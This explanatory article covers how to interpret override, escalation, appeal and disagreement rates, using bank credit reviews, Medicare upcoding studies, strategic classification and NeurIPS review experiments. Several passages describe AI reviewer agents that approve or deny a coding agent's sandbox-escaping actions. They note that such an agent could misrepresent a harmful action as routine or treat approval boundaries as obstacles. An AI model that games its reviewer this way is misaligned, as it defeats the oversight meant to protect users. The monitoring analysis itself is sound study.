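# Override, Escalation and Disagreement Rates: Telling Gaming from Honest Disagreement

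## What do override, escalation, appeal and disagreement rates count?

Override, escalation, appeal and disagreement rates measure how often a decision gets a second judgement, and how often that judgement differs from the first. Banks, courts, scientific journals and software companies keep these figures because each has one party check another's work. Managers and auditors watch them for signs of trouble. A rise may mean that someone has started gaming the system, but it may equally come from harder or different cases or a new way of counting, so the rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

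### Makers and checkers

The vocabulary comes from banking. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes payments that need both a maker, who creates the request, and a checker, who verifies and releases it. The checker may catch a mistyped account number, a scam that fooled the maker, or an attempted theft by the maker. The firm uses a payment's type and value to decide whether it needs a checker.

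Lending works in much the same way, with more room for judgement. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, describe the procedure at six Swiss retail banks. A statistical model rates a small business from 1 (most likely to default) to 8, using its accounts, its repayment history and a loan officer's answers to seven questions about its management and prospects. The loan officer then proposes either this rating or a different one, and must file a report giving reasons for any change. The proposal either stands or goes to a credit officer, who accepts or corrects it, depending on the loan officer's rank and how much the bank has at stake with the client. In the second case, the loan officer is the maker and the credit officer is the checker. Their incentives differ, because the loan officer's pay and promotion depend partly on the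 volume of lending, while the credit officer's career prospects depend on the quality of the loans.

The maker and the checker can both be machines. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and which networks it can reach. It needs approval for any action outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setup in which a second agent reviews these requests. The reviewer receives a compact transcript of the session and the exact action proposed, then approves or denies the action and gives a rationale. After a denial, the coding agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. The user can override the denial to allow one retry of that action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

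### The rates as fractions

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Proposals that the checker replaced | All proposals that the checker reviewed |
| Escalation rate | Cases that the lower level sent up | All cases that the lower level handled |
| Appeal rate | Decisions that an affected party contested | All decisions open to appeal |
| Overturn rate | Decisions that the review reversed | All decisions that the review considered |
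| Disagreement rate | Pairs of judgements that differ | All pairs of judgements on the same cases |

Tasche (2012) formally defines the override rate in *Bounds for rating override rates*. A statistical model produces a proposed rating g* for a borrower, and credit experts then settle on a final rating g. If the bank completes n of these rating actions in a year, the override rate is the number in which g differs from g*, divided by n. A one-grade change counts as much as a five-grade change, and a borrower rated three times in the year counts three times.

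Any such figure also has to specify whose decision was replaced, and by whom. At the Swiss banks, the loan officer may replace the model's rating and the credit officer may then replace the loan officer's, so one file can hold two overrides in opposite directions. Brown and colleagues call the loan officer's change an "override" and the credit officer's a "correction", but each replaces another party's proposal. The figure also has to separate overrides by direction. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), defines a low-side override as the approval of an applicant who scores below the cutoff, and a high-side override as the refusal of one who meets it. If a bank approved more applicants below the cutoff and refused fewer who met it, its total could stay the same.

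The affected party starts an appeal, while the decision-maker starts an escalation. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them appeal, and the review reverses 20 refusals. The appeal rate is 5% and the overturn rate is 40%, but the lender has changed its answer to 2% of those it refused. The 40% describes only the 50 refusals that were appealed. If the lender divided appeals by all its decisions, including approvals, the appeal rate would be lower and would fall further whenever approvals rose.

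A disagreement rate requires at least two judges to decide the same case, preferably without seeing each other's answers. An override is weaker evidence of what the checker would have decided alone, because the checker starts from the maker's proposal. With more than two judges, the rate also depends on whether the tally counts pairs of judges or whole cases. If one of three judges dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, but a tally of cases with any disagreement counts the whole case. Adding a judge to a panel can raise the rate on that tally but never lower it.

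### When the denominator moves

Suppose a bank sends only large loans to its credit officers for review. They review 200 ratings a month and change 30, an override rate of 15%. The bank then lowers the threshold for review, which adds 300 routine renewals, and the officers change 3 of those. The override rate drops to 6.6% (33 of 500), although the officers treat large loans the same way as before.

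The overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of case, weighted by each kind's share of the queue. These shares are the case mix. Large loans now make up 40% of the queue and routine renewals 60%, so the overall rate is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 1% = 6.6%. The overall rate can change because the case mix changes, because the rate within some kind of case changes, or both.

With AI agents, the choice of denominator can change the denial rate more than tenfold. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies 7. The escalation rate is 7.2%. The denial rate is about 1% of reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions. Both denial rates are correct, but use of the 1% figure is limited to describing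 how the reviewer treats requests, while the 0.07% figure shows how often the agent's actions are refused overall.

OpenAI advises users who find too many mundane actions in review to adjust the sandbox to cover their common safe work. Suppose a team follows this advice and 500 of the approved requests no longer need review. The reviewer now denies 7 of 220 requests, or 3.2%. Its denial rate has more than tripled even though no verdict changed, and the share of all actions that end in a denial is still 0.07%.

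### The competing explanations

People who worry about a rising rate usually suspect gaming, which means reporting, contesting or reviewing a case against one's honest judgment in order to gain something. A maker games the check when, for example, a loan officer proposes a higher grade than the officer believes the client deserves, expecting the credit officer to cut it. A coding agent would be doing something similar if its request presented a harmful action as routine. A checker games the check by approving unread files to clear a queue, or by rejecting sound ones to look strict. Where a model proposes and a person checks, the override itself may be the abuse. Tasche warns that overrides can be used to hide how risky a borrower or a whole portfolio is.

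A case is ambiguous when competent, honest judges disagree about it under the same rule. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. Two careful readers may disagree about the meaning, and more training in the rule will not necessarily make them agree. A lender faces the same difficulty with a firm that has poor accounts and a large new contract.

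Honest judges also differ for reasons unrelated to the case. Chew and colleagues write the error of judge i on case j at occasion t as β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>, where β is the difficulty of the case, ρ is the judge's stable tendency, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σ is a passing slip from tiredness or distraction. When a strict credit officer replaces a lenient one, overrides rise because ρ has changed, even if nobody is gaming and the files are no harder than last year's. Turnover among checkers is therefore worth examining before other explanations.

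Distribution shift is a change in the kinds of cases that arrive. *Shift Happens*, a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines it formally: *Shift Happens* (2021) takes a case's features X and its outcome Y, and counts any change in their joint distribution, P<sub>old</sub>(X,Y) ≠ P<sub>new</sub>(X,Y), as a shift. In lending, X might include income, and Y is whether the borrower repays. The definition covers several different events:

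- In a covariate shift the features change. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which slowly undermine an old model that rates people by income.
- In a prior probability shift the proportion of defaulters changes, while defaulters look the way they always did.
- In a concept shift the link between features and outcome changes, so that after a sudden downturn the same income carries a different risk.

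Shift and ambiguity can occur together, but they don't have to. If a model rates a new type of borrower too harshly and every expert can see it, overrides rise even though the cases aren't ambiguous. The mix of cases under review can also change without a shift in the cases that arrive. In the routine renewals example, the same customers came to the bank, and only the queue for review changed.

Rates can also move because a rule or a counting method changed. The credit-scoring paper lists a sudden change of loan policy as a concept shift, but keeping the two separate is more useful because a bank knows the day it changed its own policy. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (2017) direct banks that have changed their ranking method or override policy to analyse how the change affected the frequency and scope of overrides.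 The OCC describes a chronology log, in which a bank records by date its new cutoffs, marketing campaigns and override policies, along with outside events such as recessions. Changes in counting rules can be harder to notice. For instance, Codex treats a reviewer's timeout separately from a denial, so a dashboard that began adding the two together would show a false jump in refusals.

### Gaming, error and fraud

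Auditors separate error from fraud by intention. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. A credit officer who misreads a balance sheet and overrides a sound rating has made an error. Gaming is also intentional, but it may involve no deception and break no rule. For example, an applicant who appeals every refusal because appeals are free, even when they think the refusal is correct, is gaming the appeal system but not committing fraud.

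Scholars of public management disagree about where gaming begins. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, compare three definitions. One looks only at behaviour (making measured performance appear better than it is), one adds the motive of strategic advantage, and one is based on unintended consequences. Many authors class "creative classification" as gaming and falsification as cheating, but Tenbensel and colleagues treat falsification as a form of gaming. A definition based on belief and motive best fits the problem of makers and checkers, because it separates a credit officer who disagrees from one who pretends to. However, a count of overrides records neither belief nor motive. Talk of motive needs some care when applied to a model, but the pressure on it has a clear source. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is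 optimised to complete the user's task, and that an approval boundary can become another obstacle to completing it.

Error and honest disagreement are easier to tell apart. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had annotators label pairs of sentences and explain each label in a sentence. A month or more later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, with names removed. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it. Conflicting labels that passed this test counted as legitimate variation. The procedure depends on annotators being candid, though. A loan officer who inflated a rating on purpose would stand by the explanation a month later. The IAASB similarly cautions auditors that procedures that are good at detecting error may be poor at detecting fraud.

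### The cost of confusing the causes

Suppose a credit officer corrects many ratings during a run of difficult cases, and managers mistake the corrections for obstruction. They demand explanations, and the officer corrects fewer ratings the next quarter. The override rate falls, which looks like an improvement, but the bank has lost the second opinion it employs a checker to provide. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly warns that treating all disagreement among people who label data for language models as error could erase real differences in human values.

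Mistaking gaming for honest disagreement is more comfortable than the reverse and can be more expensive. If loan officers inflate ratings and the bank attributes the resulting disputes to ambiguity, it will rewrite the guidance, arrange training and perhaps ask credit officers to give their colleagues the benefit of the doubt. The inflated ratings then go through, and the bank lends on terms that the borrowers' real risk does not justify.

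Low and falling rates need explaining too. Tasche compares the observed override rate with a "natural" one, the proportion of the model's proposed ratings that are wrong. If the observed rate is higher, the experts overrode too much or the model is weaker than predicted. If it is lower, the experts let wrong ratings stand or the model is better than predicted. Tasche regards only a rate above the natural one as a sure sign of a deficiency. That is reasonable for a bank testing its model, but too lenient for anyone testing the experts, because an expert who approves everything has an override rate of zero. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic argues that a very high approval rate suggests many users of its coding agent approve permission requests by reflex, even though most requests are probably harmless. An appeal rate can likewise fall because decisions have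 improved or because applicants have concluded that appealing is a waste of time.

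## Why can the rate alone not show the cause?

An override rate depends on the share of ambiguous cases, the number of proposals that makers know to be wrong, how often checkers catch those proposals, and how often checkers make mistakes themselves. The rate alone does not reveal any of these quantities because different combinations of them can produce the same rate, as invented figures for a single bank illustrate.

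### The same rise from three causes

Suppose the bank's checkers review 1,000 cases a month. In 900 of them, the answer is clear enough that any competent and honest judge would reach it. The other 100 are ambiguous. The makers propose the right answer in every clear case, but the checkers mistakenly override 2% of these, or 18 cases. In the ambiguous cases, makers and checkers honestly disagree 32% of the time, which adds 32 overrides. The bank counts 50 overrides, a rate of 5%.

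A few months later it counts 80. Any one of these changes would be enough:

- In case A, ambiguous cases double to 200 and clear ones fall to 800. Nobody behaves differently. The checkers override 16 clear cases (2%) and 64 ambiguous ones (32%).
- In case B, makers misreport 60 clear cases, which means that they propose an answer they know to be wrong. The checkers catch 52% of these (about 31) and wrongly override 2% of the other 840 clear cases (about 17). The ambiguous cases add the usual 32.
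- In case C, the makers are honest, but the checkers needlessly override 5.33% of the clear cases. That makes 48, and the ambiguous cases again add 32.

The causes can also mix. Half of change A and half of change B together give 150 ambiguous cases and 30 misreports, and the total is still 80.

The bank learns more by counting clear and ambiguous cases separately. Its checkers override 16 clear cases in A but 48 in each of B and C. To tell B from C, the bank has to find out whether those 48 overrides were right. It can use blind re-review, in which someone judges the case again without knowing what the maker and checker decided. If the re-reviewers get clear cases right, they will uphold about 31 of the 48 overrides in B (65%) and none in C.

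Re-reviewing the overrides misses the other 29 misreports in B, because the checkers approved them. Makers who know what checkers miss can get many more misreports through. In case D, they again misreport 60 clear cases, but choose ones that the checkers cannot distinguish from sound proposals. The checkers override these at the same 2% rate as any other clear case, so they stop about one by luck. The bank counts 50 overrides, the override rate stays at 5%, and about 59 misreports go through. Loan officers do something similar when they inflate the ratings that their colleagues seldom correct.

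| | Start | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 900 | 800 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Ambiguous cases | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides of clear cases | 18 | 16 | 48 | 48 | 18 |
| Overrides of ambiguous cases | 32 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| All overrides | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Clear-case overrides that re-review upholds | 0 | 0 | about 31 | 0 | about 1 |
| Misreports that the checkers approve | 0 | 0 | about 29 | 0 | about 59 |

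The makers misreport equally often in B and D, but the checkers stop 52% of the misreports in B and only 2% in D. If D had been the bank's normal state for years and the checkers then learned to recognise about half of the misreports, the rate would rise from 5% to 8%, while the number of misreports getting through would fall from 59 to 29. A manager who thought the rise meant that gaming had just begun would be wrong, because the makers had been misreporting just as often for years. If the manager pressed the checkers to bring the rate back down, more misreports would get through again.

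To find case D at all, the bank has to re-review approvals as well as overrides. In D the checkers approve 882 clear cases, and about one in fifteen of those approvals is wrong. (How many to sample is a separate question.)

Sorting cases into clear and ambiguous works only if whoever does it doesn't look at the result first. If the bank called every disputed file ambiguous, B and C would show no overrides of clear cases, and both would look like A. A maker who is gaming has a reason to encourage this, because they can then defend their overrides as judgement calls.

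Re-review does not establish motive either. Sixty honest mistakes by badly trained makers would produce the same figures as sixty lies. In case C, the checkers may be careless, or they may be rejecting sound proposals to look strict. One way to make progress is to model what each party gains from a false report and ask how much of that can be inferred from the figures.

### A model of the willingness to game

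Medicare Advantage, a health insurance programme in the United States, has this problem on a large scale. Private insurers report their members' diagnoses to the government, which pays more for sicker members. An insurer can therefore make more money by reporting illnesses its members do not have, which is called upcoding. The insurer is in effect the maker, and the government's auditors, who examine only a small sample of reports, are the checker. If an insurer reports a high rate of diabetes, it may be upcoding, or many of its members may have the disease.

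Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, tried to work out from such reports which agents (here, the insurers) game the most. In their model an agent's members have a true diagnosis rate t, and the agent chooses the rate r that it reports so as to maximise

R(r) − λ c(r − t).

R is the payout, which rises with r at a constant or diminishing rate. The function c measures what an agent loses by departing from the truth, such as the effort of producing evidence or the risk of a penalty. It is zero when r = t and rises at an increasing rate as r moves above t. λ, which Chang and colleagues call the gaming deterrence parameter, scales that loss. An agent with a lower λ is more willing to game.

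At the agent's best choice, a small further increase in r brings in exactly as much as it costs, so R′(r) = λ c′(r − t), and therefore

λ = R′(r) / c′(r − t).

The government sees the reported rate r but not the true rate t. If t were zero, every reported diagnosis would be false and λ would take its lowest possible value, R′(r)/c′(r). As t approaches r, the agent's exaggeration approaches zero and λ grows without limit. The same r is therefore consistent with any λ at or above that lowest value, and the government would need to know t to determine λ.

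Ranking agents by the lower bound is the same as ranking them by the reported rate, because the bound falls as the rate rises and depends on nothing else about the agent. Chang and colleagues give an example in which this ranking is wrong. They set R(r) = r and c(x) = x², so an agent reports t + 1/(2λ). Agent 1 has λ = 10 and fairly healthy members, of whom 5% have the diagnosis, and it reports 10%. Agent 2 has λ = 30 and sicker members, of whom 12% have the diagnosis, and it reports about 13.7%. Half of agent 1's reported diagnoses are false, compared with roughly an eighth of agent 2's. Yet the lower bound is 5 for agent 1 and 3.66 for agent 2, which makes agent 2 look like the worse offender.

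### Comparing agents on the same cases

The reported rates rank the two agents wrongly because the agents have different members. Chang and colleagues prove that one agent has a lower λ than another exactly when it would report a higher rate for the same people. In the example, agent 1 reports 10% for its members, and agent 2 would report 6.7% for them. Agent 2 reports 13.7% for its own members, and agent 1 would report 17% for them. Either comparison identifies agent 1 as the more willing to game. The theorem gives only the order of the λs, not their sizes.

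Nobody can observe what a different insurer would have reported about the same member at the same time, since each member has one insurer at a time. An analyst has to estimate it, for instance by comparing what two insurers report about similar people, and the estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions. One is exchangeability, which requires the recorded characteristics to capture everything that influences both which agent gets a case and what is reported about it. Another is overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of going to any of the agents. A bank could satisfy both by assigning files to its loan officers at random.

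The agents must also share the same payout and cost functions and differ only in λ. If one loan officer earned a larger bonus than another for the same inflated rating, a low estimate of λ might reflect the bonus rather than the officer's scruples. Chang and colleagues therefore excluded from their Medicare data everyone who also qualified for Medicaid, because the government uses a different payment formula for them.

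The first test used simulated data, so the agents' true order, from most to least willing to game, was known. Twenty agents handled 500 cases each, and the simulation varied how much the case mix differed from agent to agent. When it differed a lot, the seven agents ranked highest by the best causal method included, on average, 86% of the five worst offenders. The top seven from an outlier detector, which looks for unusual records, included 52%.

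In the simulation, ranking the agents by their raw reported rate found fewer of the worst offenders than choosing at random, because the agents most willing to game had the healthiest members. Averaged over every possible number of audits, the share of worst offenders found was 0.299 for the raw rate and 0.473 for random choice. Chang and colleagues chose the values of λ so that the raw rate would work when case mixes were alike and fail when they were far apart. The simulation therefore shows that a raw rate can mislead this badly, but not how often it does. When all the agents had the same case mix, the causal method had no advantage over the outlier detector (0.614 against 0.648).

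The test on real records is much less convincing. Private insurers' claims are not widely available, so Chang and colleagues studied healthcare providers instead of insurers, using records for 37,893 people whose care Medicare paid for directly. They treated each US state as one agent, because health policy and access to care differ between states. Their method ranked the states by how readily doctors and hospitals there diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, given each patient's demographic details and earlier diagnoses. The true order was unknown, so they compared the ranking with 104 statistics about the states' health systems. The strongest positive correlation, 0.294 (p = 0.036), was with the proportion of outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology providers that operate for profit. The ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals came next, at 0.272 (p = 0.053).

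Both correlations fit the suspicion that a profit motive encourages upcoding. But if the ranking were unrelated to any of the 104 statistics, about five would still reach p < 0.05 by chance.

### Honest leniency and false reports

The model's main weakness is that it treats every departure from the truth as gaming. A third insurer might ignore the payout but have doctors who sincerely use a low threshold for diagnosing diabetes, and so find it in 10% of members where the accepted standard would find 5%. Its figures would match agent 1's, so the model would give it the same λ of 10. Comparing the insurers on the same members would not help, because the lenient doctors would report more diabetes than agent 2 whichever members were used.

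In the model, the true rate depends only on members' recorded characteristics, so if an insurer's better screening found real illnesses that other insurers overlooked, those illnesses would count against that insurer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out differences in the quality of care.

For the bank, the method can therefore deal with case A but can't establish motive. If one loan officer's proposals are more generous than another's on comparable files, the case mix doesn't explain the difference. The officer may be inflating ratings or may honestly think better of small firms. Motive is even harder to judge when files are ambiguous, because there is no single true answer to compare the proposals with.

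A later application to the insurers themselves, *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), makes more modest claims. It ranks 427 insurance contracts by how intensively they report diagnoses, using data on 128,455 people who had just moved from traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. It compares contracts only within the same local market and adjusts for each person's health risk in the year before the move. The resulting ranking correlated only weakly with one based on unadjusted risk scores (0.191, where 1 means the same order), so an auditor who relied on the unadjusted scores would have started with largely different contracts.

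Chang, Qiu and colleagues also checked whether patients with a reported illness received treatment for it. These patients received relevant procedures and prescriptions less often under contracts near the top of the ranking. This could mean that some of the diagnoses were false, that the insurer recorded milder cases, or that it provided less care. Chang, Qiu and colleagues recommend using the ranking to decide whom to audit first and say that it is not "definitive evidence of improper reporting".

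A more direct test looks at what happens to the patients afterwards. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a real illness affects later health and a false report of one does not. Suppose an illness raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points in records that nobody had a reason to falsify, but an insurer's members with a reported diagnosis have a risk only 15 points higher than similar members without one. If the insurer reports every true case, a quarter of its reported diagnoses must be false, since 0.75 × 20 = 15.

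The general formula is

misreporting rate = (τ′ − τ) / δ′.

Here τ is the apparent effect of the illness in the insurer's own data. The effects τ′ and δ′ are estimated from the clean records, τ′ for people like those the insurer reported as ill and δ′ for people like those it reported as healthy. In the example, the formula gives (20 − 15)/20, or 25%. The method requires complete reporting of true cases, the same effect of the illness among comparable people in both sets of records, and no hidden factor that influences both the illness and the risk of death.

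Zapzalka and colleagues applied this to Medicare Advantage, where some diagnoses raise an insurer's payment. They used diagnoses that do not affect payment as a control, because insurers have no financial reason to invent them. The estimated misreporting rate was well above zero for two diagnoses that affect payment, but not significantly different from zero for two that do not. For one of the payment diagnoses, they also estimated rates by insurer, and two of the five insurers had rates significantly above zero.

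Comparing diagnoses that raise an insurer's payment with diagnoses that don't comes closer to showing motive than anything in the ranking method. The formula alone cannot distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake, since neither affects a patient's health. But a careless or lenient insurer would presumably get both kinds of diagnosis wrong, so errors that appear only where they raise payment are hard to explain as honest mistakes. The evidence is still narrow because it covers only two diagnoses of each kind. A bank could make a similar comparison by checking whether loans with generous ratings default more often than expected from their ratings, and whether this happens only where the loan officer had something to gain.

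The clean records may not be clean, though. Zapzalka and colleagues treat traditional Medicare as free of any incentive to misreport. But Chang and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, had looked for upcoding in that programme because doctors and hospitals may add diagnoses to get paid more. If the supposedly clean records contain false diagnoses, the illness will appear less deadly than it is, and the method will understate how much the insurers misreport.

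### Gaming or improvement?

People may also respond to a check by changing how they actually work. Suppose credit officers tend to reject thinly documented files, so loan officers attach more documents and overrides fall. Collecting the documents may make the loan officers' ratings more accurate. But if well-documented files had better ratings in the past only because careful officers happened to document more, the extra documents don't improve the ratings. The override rate falls by the same amount in both cases.

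Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give this distinction a formal definition. Let Y be the quality that a decision-maker cares about. A decision rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average of Y:

I = E[Y after people respond] − E[Y] > 0.

Otherwise the rule encourages gaming. The definition considers only effects, not belief or motive, so someone who works hard at a useless exercise, sincerely hoping to improve, counts as gaming. It therefore does not distinguish honest makers from dishonest ones.

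Their main example is a software company that favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages applicants to improve. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't improve their skill. The company's existing records would show the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

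Miller and colleagues prove that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Their argument supposes a procedure that receives data and a description of how hard each change is for people, and returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports failure if none exists. Suppose two variables, such as contributions and skill, are causally linked, and people can change only their contributions. The procedure will find a rule that improves skill if contributions cause skill, and will report failure if skill causes contributions, so its output shows the direction of causation. Repeating this test for every linked pair reveals the direction of every link in the causal graph, which observational data alone generally cannot do.

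Miller and colleagues describe their theorems as "not hardness results per se", because experiments and background knowledge can often supply the missing causal information. They also show that a rule can rely on a feature that does not cause the outcome and still encourage real improvement rather than gaming. A test score does not cause skill, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, a rule based on the score will still make people more skilled.

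Later work has mostly looked for ways to obtain the causal knowledge. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, accept that some causal assumption is unavoidable and list two ways to learn from people's responses. A decision-maker can vary the rule and observe what follows, or use the differences between rules already published as a kind of natural experiment. They note that both methods had been worked out only for regression, where the prediction is a number rather than a yes or no. A survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), points out the advantage of being able to intervene and describes a system that repeatedly retrains its model, using people's strategic changes to learn which features matter.

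*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows how knowing which features are causal can help a decision-maker. In the paper, a case is ambiguous if some hidden factor could tip its outcome either way. If everyone whose case is ambiguous can improve enough to make it unambiguous, a suitably demanding rule based only on causal features makes no errors after people have responded to it. Under a rule that also uses other features, people may spend their effort on changes that don't affect the outcome. However, the decision-maker must know which features are causal to base a rule only on them.

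Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, don't use a list of causal features and instead assume that the link between features and outcomes stays the same when people change their features. For the software company, this means that an applicant who doubles their contributions becomes as likely to be a good programmer as someone who already had that many. That may be true, but the company needed to find out whether it is. The assumption fails in an example from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), in which loan applicants open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores and are no more likely to repay.

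## How much do referees disagree, and how much of that is strategic?

Scientific conferences can measure disagreement more directly than most banks can, because they can have two committees review the same paper without either knowing the other's decision. Differences between their decisions could come from ambiguity, error or strategic refereeing, in which a referee marks a paper up or down for personal gain. They can't come from changes in the papers or the rules, since these are the same for both committees.

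### Two committees for one paper

In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same sample of papers. Cortes and Lawrence, that year's programme chairs, ran the experiment and look back on it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They drew about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers randomly between the committees. They divided the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews, by hand so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Authors answered each committee's reviews separately. Four papers dropped out, and the committees decided the other 166 as follows.

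| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. That was roughly what people had expected. Cortes had predicted 25%, Lawrence had predicted 20%, and the median answer in a public forecast was about 30%. Most of the discussion was about another result in the same table. Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted, so about half the papers at the conference would have been different with another committee.

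Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the experiment as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, which received 9,122 submissions. They duplicated 10% of the papers without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. These figures are close to those of 2014, although researchers had often complained that reviewing was getting noisier as the conference grew.

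The disagreement rate depends on how one counts withdrawn papers. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement because neither committee accepted them. Without them, the rate is 203 of 764, or 26.6%. Including them is reasonable, since authors mostly withdraw papers that seem likely to be rejected. But excluding them raises the rate by 3.6 points, more than the difference between 2014 and 2021.

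Authors may also have affected the result. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented only on that copy. This could have made the two decisions differ, though probably not often, since the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers.

### Why the committees differed

Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts:

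y<sub>ij</sub> = f<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>.

In the model, f<sub>i</sub> is the quality that all reviewers see in paper i, b<sub>j</sub> is how strict or generous reviewer j is overall, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is reviewer j's personal opinion of paper i. When fitted to about 6,000 scores, the model has estimated variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Differences in strictness therefore account for less than a tenth of the variation, and half of the remaining variation comes from opinions that the other reviewers did not share.

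In the model, the correlation between two reviewers' scores, after correcting for strictness, is 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 that they observed between the two committees' average scores. But averages should agree better than single scores, because personal opinions partly cancel out. If the opinions of three reviewers were independent, the correlation between committees would be 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, so the committees agreed less than the model implies. Perhaps reviewers who discuss a paper move towards each other, so that their opinions no longer cancel out.

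A simulation by Cortes and Lawrence supports the same conclusion. It assumes three reviewers per paper and predicts that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first accepted. The actual figure was 51%, but it has a standard error of about 8 points because there were only 43 accepted papers, so chance could explain the gap.

In 2021 the programme chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the committees had disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, respondents said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. According to their comments, sometimes one committee was just feeling more generous, and sometimes experts disagreed about how much a contribution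 was worth or how serious a weakness was. In other cases one committee missed a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other had found, which is error rather than ambiguity.

When they made their recommendations, the area chairs also marked which decisions could have gone up or down a grade. If a poster that could have gone down counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a rejection that could have gone up counts as agreeing with a poster, disagreement drops from 23.0% to 16.0%. So nearly a third of the disagreements involved a paper that at least one committee had marked as a close call. By contrast, there were 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

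Nobody can tell from these figures how many reviews were strategic. A referee who wants a rival's paper rejected will presumably write about its limitations, as a sincere critic would, so an area chair who reads the review later may well classify the disagreement as a genuine difference of opinion. The 48% figure for borderline papers seems more trustworthy than the 7% figure for people who admitted that the other committee was right, because people have an obvious reason to stand by their own decision.

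### Disagreement and the acceptance rate

Two committees that decided by lottery would still agree on many papers. Suppose each accepts a share a of the papers at random. The chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is a(1 − a), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so they disagree on a share

2a(1 − a).

At an acceptance rate of 25%, that is 37.5%. Kappa measures how far real committees improve on this:

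κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (chance disagreement).

In 2014, committee 1 accepted 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) and committee 2 accepted 44 (26.5%). If they had decided independently, they would have disagreed on 0.259 × 0.735 + 0.741 × 0.265, or 38.7%, of the papers. They actually disagreed on 25.9%, so kappa is 1 − 0.259/0.387, or about 0.33. In 2021 the observed disagreement rate was 23.0% and the rate expected by chance was 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.35. The disagreement rate fell by almost three points between the two experiments, but agreement beyond chance barely improved.

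Turning the formula round gives the disagreement that a given kappa produces:

disagreement = (1 − κ) × 2a(1 − a).

With kappa at 0.33, a conference that accepts 10% of its papers has a disagreement rate of about 12%. If it starts accepting 25%, the disagreement rate doubles to about 25%, even though nobody's judgement has changed.

The same thing happens to real reviews in the 2021 data. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' notes to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient. In the strictest version, the conference accepts only the papers that the committees chose for talks (orals and spotlights) and no posters. All rows of the table use the same papers and committees.

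| What the conference accepts | Acceptance rate | Chance disagreement | Observed disagreement | Kappa | Accepted papers that the other committee rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks only | 3.1% | 5.9% | 5.4% | 0.08 | 88.8% |
| Actual choices, minus posters that could go down | 16.0% | 26.9% | 20.3% | 0.25 | 63.2% |
| Actual choices | 22.7% | 35.1% | 23.0% | 0.35 | 50.6% |
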